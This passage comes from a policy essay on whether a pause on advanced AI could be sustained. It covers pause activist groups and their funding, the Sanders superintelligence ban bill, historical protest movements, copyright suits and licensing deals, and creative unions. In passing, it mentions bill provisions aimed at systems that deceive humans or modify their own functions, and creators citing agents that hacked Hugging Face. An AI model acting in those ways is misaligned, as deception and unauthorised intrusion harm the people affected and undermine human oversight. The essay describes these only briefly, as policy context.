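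Good Ventures has already made a smaller withdrawal. By January 2025, it had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI. It may have had good reasons in each case. But a pause of five years or more would need support from both parties, and these groups were among the best placed to win it.

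Money a donor has already given is much safer. The Future of Life Institute does not need Buterin to stay interested in AI or to agree with how it spends his gift. Anthropic's founders could give a pause campaign the same independence by endowing it before the law passes, while their shares are still worth a great deal and they have no losses to recover.

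## Activist networks

Most of the money in AI safety goes to research, and groups that campaign for a pause get very little of it. They rely on volunteers instead. Volunteers could be a separate source of strength, because their support doesn't depend on a donor's continued interest. But these groups have far more signatures than volunteers, and most of the groups would struggle without a few large donors.

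PauseAI began in 2023 and wants an international treaty to stop the development of more advanced general-purpose AI until somebody knows how to make it safe. It has a presence in more than 15 countries and ran on less than $600,000 for its first three years. Its British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI US, which has its own leadership and finances, has three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, according to a fundraising appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. That budget is less than 0.1 per cent of what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

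PauseAI US reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails. If every call and email had gone to Congress, each member would have received about nine. The British chapter has had more success with legislators. In August 2025, 63 UK politicians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had released a model without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to a newer model. The letter may have contributed to that decision, though Google could have had other reasons.

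The other groups use different methods. Stop AI, a small group in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban and blocks the doors of OpenAI's offices. Police have arrested several of its members. ControlAI, in London, mainly briefs legislators, and by December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 UK parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked on the theory of safe AI for about two decades before it began campaigning for an international halt. The Future of Life Institute publishes open letters and makes grants to other groups. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is behind Team Human, a campaign in which YouTube creators ask viewers to sign a call for a global slowdown.

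### Signatures and hours

The size of the movement depends on what counts as support. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers, but subscribing to a channel does not mean signing anything. Many subscribers probably follow several of the creators, and some of the channels are popular with children.

PauseAI has listed more than 2,000 members of its Discord chat server and more than 100 volunteers. Both figures are probably out of date, but they suggest that about one in twenty members volunteered.

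| What people did | How many | For which group |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribed to a creator who signed | Over 300 million, with overlaps | Team Human |
| Signed the 2025 superintelligence statement | Over 100,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Joined a chat server | Over 2,000 | PauseAI |
| Marched in London in November 2026 | Up to about 1,000 | PauseAI |
| Volunteered | Over 100 | PauseAI |
| Worked for a salary | 3 | PauseAI US |

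Signing a petition, like Olson's handshake, takes so little effort that people will do it for a cause they would never give money to. Legislators know that a signature is therefore very weak evidence that someone will remember the issue at the next election. Coming to a meeting is stronger evidence, because the constituent has given up an afternoon.

Some volunteers give up much more than that. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She now writes about AI safety, hands out leaflets and helps to organise protests for PauseAI. Olson's arithmetic cannot explain her choice, since her work barely changes her own chance of survival. PauseAI also offers a few volunteers a small selective incentive. It set out to raise €21,000 to pay at least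 ten of them €175 a month through 2026, so that they could do more than "squeeze in a few hours on weekends".

Protests have grown quickly from a very low base. Until spring 2025, the British chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 about 300 marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, although half came from Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already does. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at PauseAI's rally of 21 November 2026 at around 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only that hundreds took part.

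*One year of PauseAI UK* estimates very roughly that attendance doubles every seven months, and describes a hypothetical march of a million people in Westminster. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten doublings, or almost six years. PauseAI UK expects a frightening but survivable AI disaster to speed up this growth.

Its other scenario is a lobby of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 in each MP's constituency, like the American sugar lobby. The comparison is awkward because the sugar lobby's callers had a concentrated interest. They could keep a congressman's phone ringing for five weeks because they made pumps and boxes for sugar producers and thought they would lose their jobs. PauseAI would need the same persistence from people who have no more at stake than their neighbours.

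A movement that anyone can join has little control over who becomes associated with it. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

### Whose money it is

The activists mostly do not raise their money from thousands of small donors. At least four of the groups have relied heavily on a few large sources. Small-donor funding would add a resource that the philanthropists could not withdraw.

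Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift accounts for most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth. In 2021 MIRI received about $20 million from Buterin and one anonymous cryptocurrency donor. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of MIRI's late 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years. The Center for AI Safety received more than $9 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 2022 and 2023. PauseAI UK's only funder was the global PauseAI organisation, which could pay for it only until the middle of 2026. The chapter then needed to raise £100,000 a year itself, and its first appeal brought in about £5,000 from individuals.

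The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to the group, which would cover almost half of its projected budget. Much of that money presumably came from Buterin originally. PauseAI US had looked like an exception because Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that it had "no big funders" and that Open Philanthropy would not support it for political reasons.

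Adding the activists' budgets to those of the philanthropic funders would therefore count the same money twice. But no donor pays for most of the volunteers' hours, and the organisations can survive on very little money. PauseAI expected its global organisation to run out of money in October 2026, yet it still held its largest rally that November.

### From open letters to a bill

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause and collected more than 30,000 signatures, but the pause did not happen. In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,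 two of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

In September 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Organisations can bring members and staff, unlike individual signatories, but the total counts both together, so it is a poor measure of how many people support the call.

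The biggest result so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill's two main provisions would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has written safety rules.

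After that, companies would submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and need its approval before releasing one. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

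The ban may reach further than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's newest model might already count as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means roughly human-level ability. A regulator could therefore read the ban on deployment as covering models that people already use, which would make the bill a pause with limits on use. The bill's temporary pause has no fixed length, and a department that wrote its rules quickly could end it within a year or two.

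Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, unveiled the text on 23 September, before it had a bill number. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

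Activists can claim some of the credit for the bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, which would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, met Sanders the month before. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* notes that the bill cites both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. But Sanders has fought the political power of billionaires for decades, and AI companies would have been a natural target for him even if no one from MIRI had spoken to him. The activists seem to have supplied the idea of a ban on superintelligence and the experts to vouch for it. They didn't need a mass membership to do that, though they might need one to get the bill passed.

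### How broad a message

Activists disagree about whether they can recruit that membership by talking mainly about extinction. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy thinks AI safety will never match the industry's power unless it joins with constituencies that have power of their own. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI safety, says a small, homogeneous group cannot speak for everyone AI affects. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, which partly supports their view.

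Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He argues that the measures that attract popular support, such as a halt to data centres, are often poor policy, and that a movement trying to satisfy everybody would end up dropping the issue of extinction. He sees the field's best assets as the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and thinks a clumsy mass campaign could damage both. PauseAI UK does want a movement but keeps to a single issue. Its name contains its main demand, which makes that demand harder to weaken, and avoiding other causes helps it stay non-partisan.

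Protest turnout does not yet favour either the groups with broad complaints about AI or those with a narrow focus on its dangers. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race, which focused on superintelligence, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. On 20 October, the new group Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, held rallies across 50 cities and college campuses for a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, with signs about water and big technology companies. In London, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, copyright, surveillance and the environment among its complaints. That march drew hundreds on 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's rally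 had drawn a similar number or more. Listing popular grievances has not been enough to draw large crowds, but both broad groups are new and the San Francisco rally was on a Tuesday, so they may yet overtake the narrow ones.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a campaign can give many reasons for a single demand. Team Human's creators say they signed because of misinformation, the environment or the agents that hacked Hugging Face, but they all ask for a slowdown. PauseAI UK also uses job losses and killer robots to introduce the subject. The danger Leicht describes comes from adding demands. If a coalition asks for a pause, a child safety law and a limit on data centres, Congress can pass the child safety law, which would cost the companies much less than a pause, and tell voters it has acted.

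Broad coalitions also look less useful after a pause is enacted. A training-only pause would leave existing models running, so people who joined because of deepfakes or job losses might go back to campaigning against those models. The people most likely to care about an obscure waiver for a new training run are those who joined because they feared new models.

### When the public stops looking

"Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, gives the standard account of how public interest in a problem fades. It describes an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first, only experts and a few interest groups notice the problem, though it may already be serious. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something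 up. In the fourth, some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and attention declines until another issue replaces it. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and laws created at the peak often survive and continue to have an effect.

Downs thought public attention to the environment would fade more slowly than attention to most issues, because pollution was visible, threatened almost everyone and had a few rich villains to blame. AI also has such villains, and activists think it threatens everyone, but a pause would take away the visibility. PauseAI UK expects that "AI progress itself will be the primary driver of our growth", with each advance frightening more people into joining. A training-only pause would stop more capable models from arriving, so the movement would lose its best means of recruiting.

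In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid little attention. Politicians had no reason to master a technical subject that would win them no votes, so they deferred to managers, who knew it well. The managers' advantage shrank when an issue became prominent, because politicians then had to worry about voters.

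The details a pause depends on are as dull as takeover law, even though AI itself is more interesting and would stay in the news because people would still be using existing models. Somebody has to decide how to measure a model's capability, whether improving an old model counts as training a new one, and which research deserves an exemption. The companies would know more about these questions than anyone else. Activists would not have to keep the whole public interested, but they would need to spot a bad exemption and make enough noise that politicians noticed.

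### The Nuclear Freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign shows how quickly even a huge movement can shrink. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like an AI pause, this was a simple demand for a halt that each side could verify. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to support a freeze and disarmament, about a thousand times as many as at PauseAI's largest rally. That autumn ten states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in nine approved it.

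Congress was slower. A freeze resolution lost in the House by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding one by 278 to 149, with an amendment that would have let the freeze lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House voted to release money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze by 58 to 40 that October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

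The movement then declined quickly. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older group, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), and in 1993 the combined organisation changed its name to Peace Action. It still exists but is far smaller.

Polls kept finding that around 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze even as the campaign lost momentum. That should worry anyone who relies on the 68 per cent of voters who, according to Team Human, favour a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that sympathetic politicians had turned the freeze into a mild symbolic gesture, while Reagan's arms talks and softer language calmed people down. The public still agreed with the activists but no longer felt the matter was urgent.

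### A core that stays

"Social Movement Continuity" (1989), by the sociologist Verta Taylor, examines a movement that had shrunk almost as far and survived, American feminism from 1945 to the mid-1960s. Most people at the time assumed it had died, and much of it had. The National Woman's Party, the militant wing of the campaign for women's votes, had claimed about 60,000 members at the end of that campaign. By 1945 it had a few thousand, and only a few hundred of them were active.

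Those few hundred went on asking Congress for an Equal Rights Amendment, which their allies had first introduced in 1923. Taylor calls this abeyance, when a movement keeps its people, aims and identity alive while it has little chance of winning. The party could keep going because its members had been committed for decades, a central leadership made the decisions, and it was a community in which friends worked and sometimes lived together. It also had a patron in Alva Belmont, a rich widow who had helped to pay for a headquarters in Washington.

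The party was ready when conditions improved. Its members lobbied for the ban on sex discrimination in employment that Congress added to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a few of them joined the new National Organization for Women two years later. Congress finally passed the Equal Rights Amendment in 1972, although too few states ratified it in time. Staying small also had drawbacks. The members were mostly white, well-off and growing old, and they had bad relations with the unions, which feared that the amendment would abolish laws protecting women workers. A movement that depends on intense commitment tends to exclude the people McCoy and Singh want to bring in.

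MIRI already fits much of Taylor's description. It has existed since 2000, and for most of that time hardly anyone outside a small community had heard of it. Its staff took the problem seriously without needing marches or frightening headlines to persuade them. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute is the equivalent of Belmont's building. PauseAI's local groups look more like the Freeze, because public alarm is driving their growth and many would probably close during a long pause.

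### After a victory

Two earlier victories are closer comparisons for activists who have won than either of these cases, because the freeze never became law and Congress kept refusing the demand that sustained the National Woman's Party.

In the late 1950s SANE campaigned against nuclear tests, which were spreading radioactive fallout. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The historian Paul Boyer described in "From Activism to Apathy" (1984) how quickly public concern about nuclear weapons then collapsed. The treaty survived without a mass movement to defend it, but the United States carried out about 700 more tests underground, which it allowed. A pause that covered only AI training could likewise stay in force while companies pushed ahead with whatever it didn't cover.

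The other victory was the vote itself. The National American Woman Suffrage Association had claimed two million members, and its successor, the League of Women Voters, kept fewer than one in ten of them after 1920. Southern states went on preventing most Black women from voting. In 1921 Addie Hunton led a delegation of 60 Black women who asked Alice Paul, the leader of the National Woman's Party, to help get the new right enforced. Paul refused, saying this was a question of race rather than sex, and the party moved on to equal rights. The party's committed core lasted for decades, but it did not defend the voting rights it had won.

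PauseAI would also have more to work for after an American law passed, since the law would achieve only part of its goal of a global treaty. This should help keep its most committed members together, but it might also draw their attention abroad while the companies were asking for exemptions in Washington.

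## Copyright holders

Large copyright holders are few, and they have plenty of money and a lot to lose, unlike most activists, who have little money and no more at stake than their neighbours. Universal, Sony and Warner control most of the world's recorded music. Five publishers dominate English-language trade books, a handful of studios dominate film, and the two biggest image libraries, Getty Images and Shutterstock, agreed in 2025 to merge. Copyright holders' trade associations had fought piracy for decades, so the industries did not have to build new organisations to fight AI companies.

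Copyright holders can also enforce their rights without winning a vote. Copyright lets the owner of a work stop others from copying it, and American courts can ordinarily award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, even if the owner cannot prove a loss. AI companies copy millions of works, so the sums grow quickly. Owners had brought 138 American copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026).

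### The main American cases

The companies' usual defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, but the AI cases mostly depend on two: whether the copier used the work for a new purpose, and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

| Case | Ruling on fair use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training was fair; building a library of pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
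| Kadrey v. Meta | Fair, because the authors offered too little evidence of harm | Other claims still open |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Not fair | Owner won on appeal |
| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | None yet | Awaiting a ruling, with a possible trial in 2027 |
| Record labels v. Suno | None yet | Warner has settled; Universal and Sony have not |
| Record labels v. Udio | None yet | Universal and Warner have settled; Sony has not |

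Bartz produced the largest payment. In 2025 a judge found that Anthropic could legally train Claude on copyrighted books but had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). About 482,000 books qualified for the case, so a jury could have awarded between roughly $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) made the deal final in July 2026.

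The settlement equaled about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue at its rate for the first half of 2026. It did not stop Anthropic from training new models. The copyright owners gave up only their claims over past training, so they can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025.

Meta won its case in 2025, but the judge, Vince Chhabria, thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would usually be illegal because of market dilution, meaning that a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it was trained on. The authors who sued Meta had hardly argued this. Contreras (2026) lists a trial still to come on other issues and no appeal yet on fair use. Other judges have been more favourable to the companies, and in February Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) described a developing consensus that training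 a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", which favours fair use.

In September 2026 an appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool using summaries from Thomson Reuters' database. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a trade association, took the ruling as a warning to chatbot makers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* points out. Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A wealthy copyright owner can put a small AI company out of business years before any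 final ruling, though this would not work on OpenAI.

The New York Times case matters most. The Times and four other groups of news publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft copied more than 10.8 million of their works to build products that answer questions readers used to bring to news sites. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim copies, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

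The publishers also want the court to count damages by article, not by newspaper issue. The Times alone claims about 6 million articles from 1928 to 2024, which would bring $4.5 billion in damages at the minimum of $750 each. The paper printed about 35,000 daily issues in those years, which would bring $26 million at the same rate. A technical ruling could therefore change the minimum damages by a factor of more than 170.

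The judge had not ruled when Rijo (2026) reviewed the arguments on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Any trial would probably come in 2027, according to *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (Axios, 2026), which discloses that Axios has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

Copyright holders can sue without winning a vote, but they have to contend with the government. In the OpenAI copyright litigation, the United States (2026) told the court that restricting language models through a misreading of fair use would hold back science and American prosperity. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants judges to treat training separately from what a model produces. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, makes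 a similar distinction. It thinks training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the judge agrees, publishers will have a claim against AI products but no say over training.

The music cases are moving more slowly. In June 2024 the three big labels sued Suno and Udio, whose models generate songs from written prompts. Universal and Sony's first case against Suno covers 560 recordings. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that they filed another in September 2026 over 60,202 more. At the maximum rate, the added recordings would be worth $9 billion, while investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno has asked the court to pause the second case, and that the motions that could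 decide the first are not due until June 2027.

### The British fight

In Britain, copyright holders had to defend existing copyright law. It lets people copy large numbers of works without permission so that software can analyse them, which is called text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government proposed extending this exception to any purpose, and musicians and publishers persuaded it to drop the plan the following year.

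A new government tried again in December 2024 with a milder version, under which AI companies could copy works unless the owner opted out. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded to its consultation, and only about 3 per cent of those who used the online survey backed the government's preferred option. National newspapers ran identical front pages against the plan on the same day, and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios in protest.

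The House of Lords, led on this by the film-maker Beeban Kidron, repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The House of Commons removed the amendments every time, and the bill became law without them in June 2025. But in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, which meant copyright owners had stopped the exception for a second time.

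Defenders of an AI pause would similarly need to block exemptions to an existing law, year after year and through changes of government. The campaign also fits Trumbull's argument about legitimacy. Large publishers and labels had the most money at stake, but Elton John and Paul McCartney spoke for the campaign and talked about young artists losing their livelihoods.

British courts have been less helpful to copyright holders. Getty sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its main copyright claims during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 it lost its remaining copyright claim and won a narrow trademark point, according to *AI Copyright et al Litigation Scoreboard*. If the ruling stands, a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without infringing copyright there, which makes the right to refuse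 much less valuable.

### Publishers and authors

The settlement in Bartz shows how differently Olson's condition applies to companies and individual authors. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement. Publishers usually split the money equally with authors, so Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts Bloomsbury's expected share at about $21 million. An author with one book can expect about $1,500.

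The court awarded the lawyers $101.6 million. If that is roughly what the case cost to bring, Bloomsbury's share would have covered about a fifth of it, so five publishers with similar shares could have paid for the case together. The author's share would have covered less than 1/60,000 of the cost.

A class action avoids this problem. Three authors sued on behalf of everyone, and their lawyers worked for a share of any winnings. The other owners only had to fill in a form. They claimed 91 per cent of the eligible books, while participation in class settlements averages below 10 per cent by some estimates. Smaller companies can also join forces, as nearly 400 local newspapers did when they sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026, according to Copyhype (2026). But a pause would not produce money for lawyers to share, so organising authors in this way would not help to defend a pause.

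Authors' guilds last longer than lawsuits. The Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI, was founded in 1912. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association offers a selective incentive, in Olson's sense, by giving authors who pay its $30 membership fee private guidance on negotiating with their publishers over money from the Anthropic settlement. They may need it, because the association's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026) reports that some textbook publishers are claiming 85 to 100 per cent of the money.

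Musicians have a similar dispute with record companies. Their American union has sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements (Tech Times, *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, 2026). The record companies and the creators both want AI developers to pay, but the record companies usually negotiate the price.

### What a licence buys

Most large owners would accept a price. The Times has sued three AI companies and licensed its work to a fourth, Amazon. In three of the best-known deals, the press reported or the companies announced these terms:

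| | News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | Disney and OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | $20 million to $25 million a year | No cash fee |
| Equity | None | None | Disney to invest $1 billion and receive warrants to buy more shares |
| Permitted uses | Showing articles in answers and improving OpenAI's products | Summaries and short excerpts in Amazon products, and training Amazon's models | Videos and images of more than 200 characters, but no training and no actors' faces or voices |

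Each deal gives the owner a different interest in AI. The Times gets its fee whether or not Amazon's AI products make money, so it mainly needs Amazon to want the articles enough to renew. News Corp's licence runs until 2029, so a five-year pause beginning in 2027 would cover the renewal talks. As an investor, Disney would have gained from anything that raised OpenAI's value, including training better models, even though its licence did not cover training. That deal collapsed in March 2026, before Disney had invested, when OpenAI closed the video app that was going to use Disney's characters.

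An owner that licenses its work to one AI company can still sue others. News Corp's subsidiary Dow Jones is suing Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Each licence can help the owner in court, because it is evidence of a market that unlicensed copying harms. OpenAI (2026) argues that the law should not count lost licence fees as a harm. If courts accept that and also rule that training is fair use, owners will have little to sell to AI companies except access to new or private material.

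The licences are also still small, and neither News Corp nor the Times depends on AI income yet. News Corp's deal brings in roughly $50 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of its revenue, and Amazon's payments are about 1 per cent of the Times's revenue.

### The Spotify example

The record labels have made this kind of change before. They sued the file-sharing service Napster in 1999 and, from 2003, thousands of people who had shared songs. Around 2008 the major labels and Merlin, an agency for independent labels, acquired about 18 per cent of Spotify for a token sum when they licensed their music to it. They later argued with Spotify about royalty rates and its free service, but they had no reason to want it closed.

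After Spotify listed its shares in 2018, Warner sold its whole stake for $504 million and credited about a quarter of the money to its artists. It kept supplying music to Spotify because the royalties were worth far more than the shares. Spotify paid the music industry about $10 billion in 2024, and streaming now provides more than two-thirds of the world's recorded music revenue.

Equity gave the labels an early reason to help Spotify grow, but regular payments made them depend on it. AI licensing has only just begun to follow this pattern. In 2025 the labels reportedly asked Suno and Udio for both fees and small stakes. Warner settled with Suno that November and granted it a licence, under which Suno would replace its existing models with licensed ones and let only paying users download songs. Warner now has a commercial interest in a company that Universal and Sony are still suing. In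 September, those two labels accused Suno of indirectly training its newest models on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

### What each kind of pause would do

A training-only pause would not affect most existing disputes. Lawsuits over past training could continue, and many would last through much of a pause. The Times sued in December 2023 and may not get a trial until 2027. But American owners generally have three years to sue, so by the fourth year of a pause, most who had not already sued over earlier frontier training would be too late. Claims over what models produce would keep arising because companies would still be selling the models.

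A pause would probably shrink the market for new training licences. AI companies could still train smaller models and would want current news for their answers, so newspapers would keep some of their income. A publisher with a large backlist or an image library with millions of old photographs would lose more, because AI companies want these archives mainly for training. Little would change for record labels, since song generators are not frontier models and a pause would probably allow Suno to keep training.

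| Copyright holder | Training-only pause | Pause with limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper that licenses its articles | Loses some training fees but keeps payments for use in answers | Could lose both |
| Publisher or library that licenses its archive | Loses much of its AI market | Loses much of its AI market |
| Label paid by a song generator | Little change | Loses income if the limits cover music |
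| Owner that refuses to license | Faces existing models but not much better ones | Faces less competition |

Some of these companies might therefore come to favour ending a pause, but at today's prices they probably would not spend much on it. A five-year pause would cost News Corp about $250 million even if it lost its entire OpenAI fee, while an AI company could lose many billions. But a newspaper owner can oppose a law in its editorials for almost nothing.

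The court cases could change this calculation, because copyright holders would have the strongest reason to oppose a pause if they won. If the Times wins and AI companies have to license everything they train on, the licensing market could grow to billions of dollars a year, and a pause would put much of it at risk. If OpenAI wins, copyright holders will have little training income to lose.

### Owners who see a rival

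A licence might not be enough for owners who think AI will take their customers. The Times spends almost $2 billion a year producing its journalism, and Amazon pays it at most $25 million. If AI answers cost the Times much more than 1 per cent of its revenue, Amazon's fee would not cover the loss. The publishers calculate that OpenAI's models could generate a million 500-word articles for about $6,800, a price no newsroom can match.

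So far, however, the Times seems to be coping. Its digital advertising revenue rose by 20.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's economist found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites less. The economist was working for one side, and a newspaper with 12 million subscribers may be safer than a small one. Readers could still leave later, when the models are better. A copyright owner who expects this has a good reason to support a halt to training, not just a fee.

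A copyright holder can refuse a licence without opposing AI. Thomson Reuters refused to license its legal database to Ross because Ross wanted to compete with it. The company now sells its own AI legal assistant, and it wants to stop rivals from copying its work while it keeps using frontier models.

Few copyright owners seem to have refused money from the Bartz settlement on principle. Only 350 people and companies validly opted out by the deadline, and their works made up less than 0.4 per cent of the total. About 100 of the authors and publishers who opted out have since sued Anthropic, which could win them more money. Even the tens of thousands of writers, musicians and actors who signed a protest statement from 2024 onwards objected to the "unlicensed use" of their work, which does not rule out licensing it.

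Individual novelists and illustrators have a better reason to want a long pause than the companies that publish them. A publisher can sell AI-assisted books and collect licence fees for its backlist. A novelist may get $1,500 once, and then has to compete with improving models for the rest of their career. But novelists can't pay for a campaign, and the publishers that could might do better without a pause.

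## Unions of actors, writers and musicians

Screenwriters and actors can strike against the studios, an option novelists don't have against their publishers. Most people who write for or perform in American film and television belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA) or SAG-AFTRA. SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members include broadcasters, dancers and stunt performers as well as actors. Hardly any member of either union stands to lose enough from AI to pay for a campaign alone. But both unions already had staff, money and experience of striking when AI became an issue, as Olson's theory of by-products would predict.

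### What holds the unions together

The big studios and streaming services negotiate jointly, and each union signs one contract with all of them that sets minimum terms for everyone. A studio therefore can't look for an actor desperate enough to sell a copy of their face for less, and no actor has to worry that a rival will undercut them by doing so. Individuals negotiating separately would find it very hard to maintain those minimums.

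Members' dues pay for negotiators, lawyers and lobbyists. The contracts also provide health insurance, which is a strong selective incentive. In early 2026 a writer qualified for cover by earning $46,759 a year under the WGA's contract. According to the WGA, it takes the contributions on almost $190,000 of earnings to pay for the average person's care. Non-union work doesn't count towards the $46,759, so writers have good reason to keep working under the union's contract.

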